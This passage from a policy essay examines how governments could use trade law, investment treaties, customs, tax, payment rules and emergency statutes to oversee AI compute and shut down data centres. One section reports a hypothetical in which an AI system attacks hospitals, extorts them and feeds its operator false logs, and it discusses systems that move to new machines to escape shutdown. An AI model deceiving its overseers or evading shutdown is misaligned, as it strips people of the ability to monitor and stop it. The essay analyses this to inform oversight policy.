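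Article 14.13 has much less effect on rules about access. It does not stop a government from counting GPUs in a data centre or requiring the operator to name its customers. It also does not seem to cover conditional tax relief like Brazil's Redata, because a company can do business without claiming it. Brazil is not a member in any case. By the end of 2025, no tribunal had interpreted the article, so its exact limits remain uncertain.

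### Services and procurement at the WTO

The World Trade Organization's services agreement (GATS) lets each member list the sectors it opens to foreign suppliers. In a listed sector, a government may not limit the number of suppliers, cap their output or favour local firms unless it reserved the right to do so. Many members made commitments on computer services in the 1990s, long before GPU rental existed.

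Old trade commitments can apply to new services. When Antigua challenged American restrictions on internet gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2005 that a United States commitment on recreational services included gambling, although the United States said it had never intended that. A government that listed data processing among its commitments could similarly find that it had opened its market to foreign GPU clouds.

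Limits on electricity are easier to defend than limits on cloud firms. A footnote to GATS excludes limits on inputs from the rule against output quotas, and power is an input to computing. Singapore's cap on new data centre capacity could benefit from this exclusion, provided officials choose among applicants without breaking other commitments.

GATS mainly protects foreign suppliers. A Chinese cloud company with a data centre in Johor could ask Beijing to complain if Malaysia treated it worse than a Japanese rival. A Chinese lab that only rents chips from a Malaysian operator is a customer, so it would have a much weaker complaint if it were refused.

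Government contracts come under a separate WTO agreement, which binds only the members that have joined it, including the UK, Singapore, Australia, Canada and the United States. At the end of 2025, Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil had not joined, though Malaysia had accepted some procurement rules in the CPTPP. When awarding contracts that the WTO agreement covers, governments may not discriminate against suppliers from other parties or impose conditions meant to promote local development, such as local content requirements. They may set only those conditions for bidders that are essential to ensure the bidders can carry out the contract.

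That last rule makes it hard to justify accrediting only hosts that identify their large private tenants. A health ministry would struggle to explain why a host must disclose that an AI lab rents another hall before it can store hospital records. It could ask who shares the host's network or has access to the building, since those facts affect the records' security. A defence ministry could go further under the agreement's security exception.

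### Claims by investors

Trade agreements mostly leave complaints to governments, but investment treaties often let a foreign company bring a claim itself before an international tribunal that can award compensation. A data centre owner might argue that new conditions destroyed the value of its investment or broke assurances that led it to build.

The tribunal in *Tecmed v Mexico* (2003) applied something like the improper-purpose test. Mexican officials had refused to renew a Spanish company's permit for a hazardous-waste landfill that local people opposed. The site's breaches were minor and posed no serious danger, so the tribunal found that the officials had acted mainly because of political pressure. It treated the refusal as an expropriation and awarded the company about US$5.5 million. A state would risk a similar finding if it closed a data centre because of its AI customer but cited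 a small breach of the centre's water permit.

Ordinary regulation is less risky. In 2016 a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim over Uruguay's cigarette-packaging rules, which applied to the whole industry and had a genuine health purpose. A reporting duty that covers every data centre and gives operators time to comply should be defensible on similar grounds. An operator with a written promise that its terms won't change would have a stronger case against such a duty.

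Protection also depends on the treaty and on what the company owns. Brazil's investment agreements generally do not let investors sue the state. India has ended many of its older treaties, though some of those treaties still protect investments made before they ended. A foreign lab that owns chips in a Malaysian data centre probably has an investment there. A lab that buys computing time by the hour may have only a contract for services, which tribunals often refuse to protect.

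### When a state pleads security

Governments accused of breaking these treaties can invoke a security exception. The WTO's agreements on goods and services allow a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances. These include war or another emergency in international relations, and trade that supplies a military establishment.

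The United States maintains that each government alone decides whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that reading in 2019, in a case about Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. The panel held that judges must decide for themselves whether an emergency exists. The state then has wide freedom to choose its response, as long as the measure could plausibly protect the interest it names. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was clearly an emergency.

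In 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium tariffs and its labelling of goods from Hong Kong, finding that the international tensions it cited were not serious enough to justify the measures. The United States appealed both decisions to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so the rulings never became binding. When China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO.

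Investment tribunals have also examined security claims closely. India cancelled a deal giving the company Devas use of satellite spectrum, partly because it said the armed forces needed the frequencies. One tribunal accepted that reason for the 60 per cent of the spectrum reserved for the military but held India liable for the rest. Another, hearing a claim by Deutsche Telekom under a more demanding treaty, rejected the security defence altogether. Compute can be divided as spectrum can, so a government that took over an entire GPU cluster for defence could have to show why it needed all of it.

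The CPTPP's exception is broader, because it lets a member take measures it considers necessary for its essential security and does not list the circumstances. This would help Malaysia answer a complaint from Japan or Australia, but not one from China, which had not joined the agreement by the end of 2025 and would have to rely on the WTO or an investment treaty. If Malaysia expelled Chinese tenants to satisfy Washington, WTO rules would require it to identify the emergency or military use that threatened its own security. The risk of losing access to American chips is a serious economic concern, but it is hard to describe as either.

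## Whether existing powers are enough

No single power does everything a government might want, so it helps to ask what an ordinary set of them could do together. Suppose a middle-income country has no AI law and no chipmakers, but does have a data protection act, an investment-screening law like Britain's, a central bank that supervises banks and payments, and US$10 million a year to spend on computing power. Like other states, it also runs a customs service, grants building permits and tax relief, and prosecutes crimes.

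Two foreign-owned data centres opened there last year. An American company runs one as a cloud service. A Singaporean landlord owns the other and leases most of it to a foreign AI lab, which imported its own chips. Each site draws 40 megawatts (MW) from the grid, a fifth of the 200 MW in the earlier example, so each can hold about 25,000 H100s.

The government has four aims. The delays below are rough estimates, because no government has used this whole set of powers on compute.

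| Aim | Best lever | Trigger | Likely delay | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn who uses large amounts of compute | Customs declarations, and tax relief that requires customer reports | The next import of chips | A few months to write the rules, then up to four years | Customers of a site that buys no new chips |
| Widen access for local researchers and firms | Public money for chip time | A budget vote and a tender | Six months to a year | The budget buys only a few hundred chips |
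| Cut off a named user | A condition in an earlier permit or tax agreement | The operator serves a customer without approval | Weeks with such a condition, perhaps years without one | The user can rent elsewhere |
| Stop a dangerous use within hours | A request to the operator, then a court order or emergency regulations | Evidence of a crime or an emergency | Minutes if the operator agrees, otherwise a day or more | Copies running elsewhere, and harm that is not yet imminent |

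### Learning who uses the chips

An import order can require anyone bringing in AI chips to declare how many they are importing, how powerful the chips are and where they will go. This identifies the actual user at the landlord's site, where the lab imports the chips, but at the American company's site the cloud provider is the importer, and the declaration includes nothing about its customers. Officials could find out who the largest customers are by granting tax relief on the chips only to companies that report them every year.

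Timing is the main weakness. Both sites are full of new chips, and each may import few more for three or four years unless it expands. Until then, officials can ask the operators to share the checks they make under the American rule on remote access, which applies worldwide. An operator that hopes to expand has some reason to agree. But those checks mainly concern parent companies in China and other embargoed countries, so officials may learn little from them about a customer from India or Britain.

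Electricity meters are no substitute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as ready for rough detection of large sites, but it can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and nobody has published its rate of false alarms. The paper gives the example of BLOOM, an openly available language model from 2022, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training:

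3,600 ÷ 24 = 150 kW

That is less than 0.4 per cent of what either site draws. Cloud providers can see much more. Software that examines power use, network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

### Paying for local access

The government needs little new authority to widen access, because it can simply buy chip time. At US$3 per chip-hour, its annual budget would keep about 380 H100s running all year:

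10,000,000 ÷ 3 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 380

If it paid 40 per cent of the bill, as India does for approved users, the same money would support about 950 chips. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, these chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, enough to train one model on the scale of GPT-4 or to support a great many university projects.

Reserving a tenth of one data centre would provide about 2,500 chips, more than twice as many as the subsidy could pay for. The government should therefore bargain for a lower price before a larger share.

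### Removing one customer

Suppose ministers believe that a company renting 2,000 chips from the American provider is building tools for cyberattacks. If the company has committed a crime in the country, police can investigate and a court may be able to order the provider to stop serving it. The government would find it harder to act if the company had broken no local law.

The data protection authority could stop the company from misusing personal data, but that would not affect a model trained on computer code. The central bank could make local banks refuse the company's payments only if a law on sanctions or money laundering applied, and a foreign company probably pays from an account abroad. Investment screeners have no new share purchase to review.

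The remaining option is a condition attached to an earlier decision, such as a tax agreement that requires state approval for any customer using more than a stated amount of computing power. Officials could then withdraw approval within weeks, after giving the customer a chance to respond. Without such a condition, they have to wait until the provider next needs something from the state, such as a grid connection, and a court may question whether the customer is relevant to that decision. The customer could also move its work to the landlord's site or to another country.

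### Stopping a dangerous use within hours

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in the United States. In its scenario, a company adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased space in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and extorts money from them. It also gives the company false logs, so nobody there notices. The original developer has no control over the adapted version, so someone has to act on the machines. The same thing could easily happen in the Singaporean landlord's building.

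Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses from mildest to most drastic. After detecting the problem, the companies involved can revoke the system's passwords and network access, shut down the model, or shut down the whole facility. If they will not, the state can try to make network companies disconnect the site and, as a last resort, cut its power. Cutting the power may not work quickly, since backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

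Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private firms refuse to act, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. Officials in the imagined country would also do better to take a court order to the landlord than to ask the electricity company to cut the power. Hacking is a crime in most countries, so a judge should have grounds for an order once an attack has begun. But running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the machines may be at a small site that officials don't know about.

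### General emergency powers

Where ordinary law is too slow, ministers may be able to use a statute written for floods, epidemics and attacks. Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary regulations with almost the force of an act of parliament. Applied to the hospital scenario, its main conditions are:

1. An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen. It must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or to security through war or terrorism. Disruption of health services can count as damage to human welfare, so an attack on many hospitals probably qualifies.
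2. The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of the emergency, and the need is urgent.
3. Existing legislation would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough.

The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if the formal procedure would cause serious delay. The regulations can ban an activity and let officials requisition or destroy property. They must be proportionate, and they lapse after 30 days, or sooner if parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them.

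On paper, a minister could order a data centre to shut down on the day of an attack. But no government had used these powers by the end of 2025, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how quickly officials could draft suitable regulations. Someone would also have to tell the operator which machines to stop.

The Act is a weaker basis for responding to a warning. Suppose an outside tester finds that a lab's unreleased model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Nobody has used it for that, and the lab says it has no plans to release it. Ministers would struggle to show that an emergency was about to happen, even though a shutdown would do the most good at this stage.

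### Proposals for an explicit power

Several legislators have proposed powers designed for this situation. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted the most detailed one as an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with 11 co-sponsors from several parties. As set out by Sobel, in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, the minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in it, on reasonable grounds to believe that:

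- something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network
- an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys caused or contributed to this
- the result is a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or loss of life

The minister would have to report to parliament within seven days. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. If officials themselves closed a site or switched off its systems to deal with an offence, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measure or order compensation.

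Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for settling who may order a shutdown but neglecting how to carry it out. Sobel's amendment largely avoids this problem, but its definitions leave a serious gap. A system counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. This might exclude an unreleased model that escaped from a lab's own tests, or one that served only customers abroad.

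The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers as a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* (Scroxton, 2026) reports that two US congressmen introduced a bill in July to let the federal government shut down rogue models in an emergency.

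The British government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available or was developed elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. This is a good argument against relying on a shutdown to control a model that already has copies abroad. It is weaker in the hospital scenario, where the harmful system runs on known machines in one building. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown will probably fail if a system can move to new machines faster than officials can find it, but they don't think every system can do this.

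### Chips rented abroad

Territorial powers are hardest to apply when a local user relies on chips abroad. Suppose a company in the imagined country rents 1,000 H100s in Finland to train a model. It imports nothing, builds nothing and sells no shares, so officials who handle customs, permits or investment screening have no reason to review it. Finnish and European authorities regulate the data centre.

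The company does have to pay the bill. At US$3 per chip-hour, a 30-day month costs:

1,000 × 720 × $3 = $2.16 million

Central banks that manage foreign exchange often require payers to give a reason for payments of this size. India's banks, for example, record a purpose code for payments abroad. The imagined central bank could add a code for rented AI chips and ask to see the contract for large payments, if its foreign-exchange law allows this. It would learn who was renting, from whom and for how much. But a cloud bill may combine AI chips with storage and ordinary servers, and a company with a foreign subsidiary can avoid these checks by paying from the subsidiary's account.

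Payment rules are a poor way to stop a company from using computing power. A company that has paid in advance can keep computing, and a ban on all payments to its provider would cut off every local business that uses that provider.

The data protection act applies wherever the chips are, provided the company uses personal data. If the company trains on its customers' records, the data protection authority can ask where it sends them and order it to stop unlawful transfers, but the authority may have few grounds for questions if the company trains on public web pages and computer code. The central bank could demand more from a bank that rented the same chips, because the central bank's outsourcing rules would cover the contract.

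Governments can also get some information through public spending. Canada's compute fund pays part of the cost of foreign chips, so officials see the contracts they support. A ministry that wants to buy a finished model can ask how much compute the supplier used and where. A company that wants neither a subsidy nor a public contract can decline to provide this information.

A state has authority over a local company that rents computing power abroad, because the company's offices and directors are in the country. But the state has no general rule requiring companies to report what they rent. Malaysia's proposed monitoring law, as ministers have described it, would not require such reports, because it concerns data centres inside Malaysia. A requirement that local companies report very large rentals anywhere in the world would cover rentals abroad, but the legislature would probably have to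 create it.

### The case for relying on existing law

Several governments think they can manage without a general AI statute. India's guidelines of November 2025 argue that existing laws can address many of the risks. For example, criminal and information technology law can cover the use of deepfakes to impersonate people. The guidelines favour targeted amendments where those laws have gaps, and a central group to coordinate ministries. Australia's national plan of December 2025 leaves regulators responsible for AI harms in their own fields. Britain's white paper of 2023 asked existing regulators to apply five common principles and warned against legislating too early.

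Using existing powers is quicker than passing a new law. Malaysia's chip directive took effect the day an official issued it. Britain had promised to pass a bill on the most advanced AI in 2025 (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*), and still had no such act in December 2026. But speed is less useful when the power doesn't cover what the state wants to govern, and Malaysia's directive did not apply to the chips that Speedmatrix was running in Johor.

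The argument from expertise holds for familiar harms. A central bank understands how a faulty loan model can hurt a bank, and an energy regulator understands what a sudden change in demand does to a grid. Neither can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Britain has dealt with this by setting up its AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to parliament by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026). The institute needed no AI statute, but it tests models by agreement with their developers, so a company can refuse. A country with US$10 million a year for compute could not easily build an equivalent.

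Rules also become outdated, and Caputo provides the best evidence of this. Most rules on advanced AI rest on the assumption that models improve mainly through larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Developers have since made large gains with "reasoning" systems, which use more compute on each answer. A model trained with less than the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations may therefore be more capable than lawmakers expected. Caputo also expects more companies to reach the frontier if pretraining matters less, which would make them harder to supervise.

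This argument is stronger against fixed training thresholds than against new laws in general. A register of who rents the most chips, for example, would cover both training and inference. Existing powers can also rely on outdated definitions. Britain's 2021 list of sensitive sectors missed many commercial data centres.

### The case against

In the imagined country, customs officers may know that the lab imported 25,000 chips, the electricity company knows how much power the building draws, and the landlord knows when the lease ends. No agency has all of this information, and each can reasonably say that dangerous AI is another agency's responsibility. A coordinating group like India's helps ministries talk to one another, but it cannot override the secrecy rules that commonly protect tax, customs and banking records.

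The larger problem is that no one has to report who a cloud provider's customers are. Officials who want the customers' names have to negotiate for them or use a power meant for something else. The more often they use such powers this way, the more likely a court is to strike down a decision because its real purpose was AI safety.

The British government has become less confident in existing law. In October 2026 Narayan said it would "legislate wherever necessary", as quoted in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government promised to prepare for major incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than those existing arrangements were designed to handle, and said it would consider how companies should report near misses.

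A week later the government proposed an amendment to the cyber bill, which Telecompaper describes mainly as a way to learn from AI incidents. But Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that what appears to be the same clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise companies that refuse.

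Smith objects that the government introduced the clause too late for proper scrutiny, and that regulation could delay Britain's access to foreign models it depends on. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. The higher European figure fits Smith's argument, but the British figure supports it less clearly because Britain had no AI statute. If regulation caused the British delays, existing law must have contributed.

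### Is compute the right thing to govern?

Ball, an American policy researcher, makes a more basic objection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He agrees that advanced AI needs advanced chips and that officials can track hardware more easily than software. This makes compute suitable for export controls, which aim to deny something to a rival. But a government has no reason to deny compute to its own economy. It wants domestic developers to make their models safe and secure, share them with the government for testing before release and tell the public about the risks, and controlling chips doesn't achieve those things.

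Ball also considers chips that check their own computations for misuse. These could help developers of open models, who can't monitor what users do. But Ball sees them as at best a security weakness required by the government, and at worst a way for the government to watch all AI computing. They might also push users towards an underground market, since people can already run sophisticated models on their own hardware.

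In Ball's alternative, government-approved private bodies would certify developers that volunteer for oversight. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. A state without an AI law could not adopt this scheme with the powers discussed here, because it would need a statute limiting people's right to sue.

The objection is strongest in the United States, where many leading developers have their headquarters and officials can regulate them directly. In the imagined country, the lab's chips may be its only substantial asset within the state's reach, and refusing them to a foreign tenant would not deprive the local economy of compute. Ball is right, though, that a list of chips and tenants doesn't show how carefully a lab tests its models. Ball also accepts that compute rules can serve narrower domestic aims, such as requiring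 strict cyber security in return for faster permits for large data centres. Existing permit and tax powers are well suited to such an exchange.

### Civil liberties

Even Heim and colleagues, who favour governing compute, warn that reports to officials could leak personal or commercial secrets. They also expect companies to try to capture regulators, and some officials to use their control for corrupt purposes or to gain more power.

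Heim and colleagues would also leave small users alone and reserve preventive controls for dangers so great that nobody could compensate the victims. They suggest legal limits on what regulators may ask, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors and public reports.

These answers work well for a new law, because its drafters can write the limits into it. Older powers often lack such limits. A central bank's purpose code, for instance, would record every company that rented even a few AI chips abroad, unless the bank set a minimum. An informal request to shut down a customer gives the customer even less protection, since the minister need not publish it and the customer may never learn who made it. New laws can also be loosely written, as Smith's complaint about the British clause suggests. But Sobel's amendment, despite its gaps, at least defines the emergency and requires the minister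 to explain the decision to parliament.
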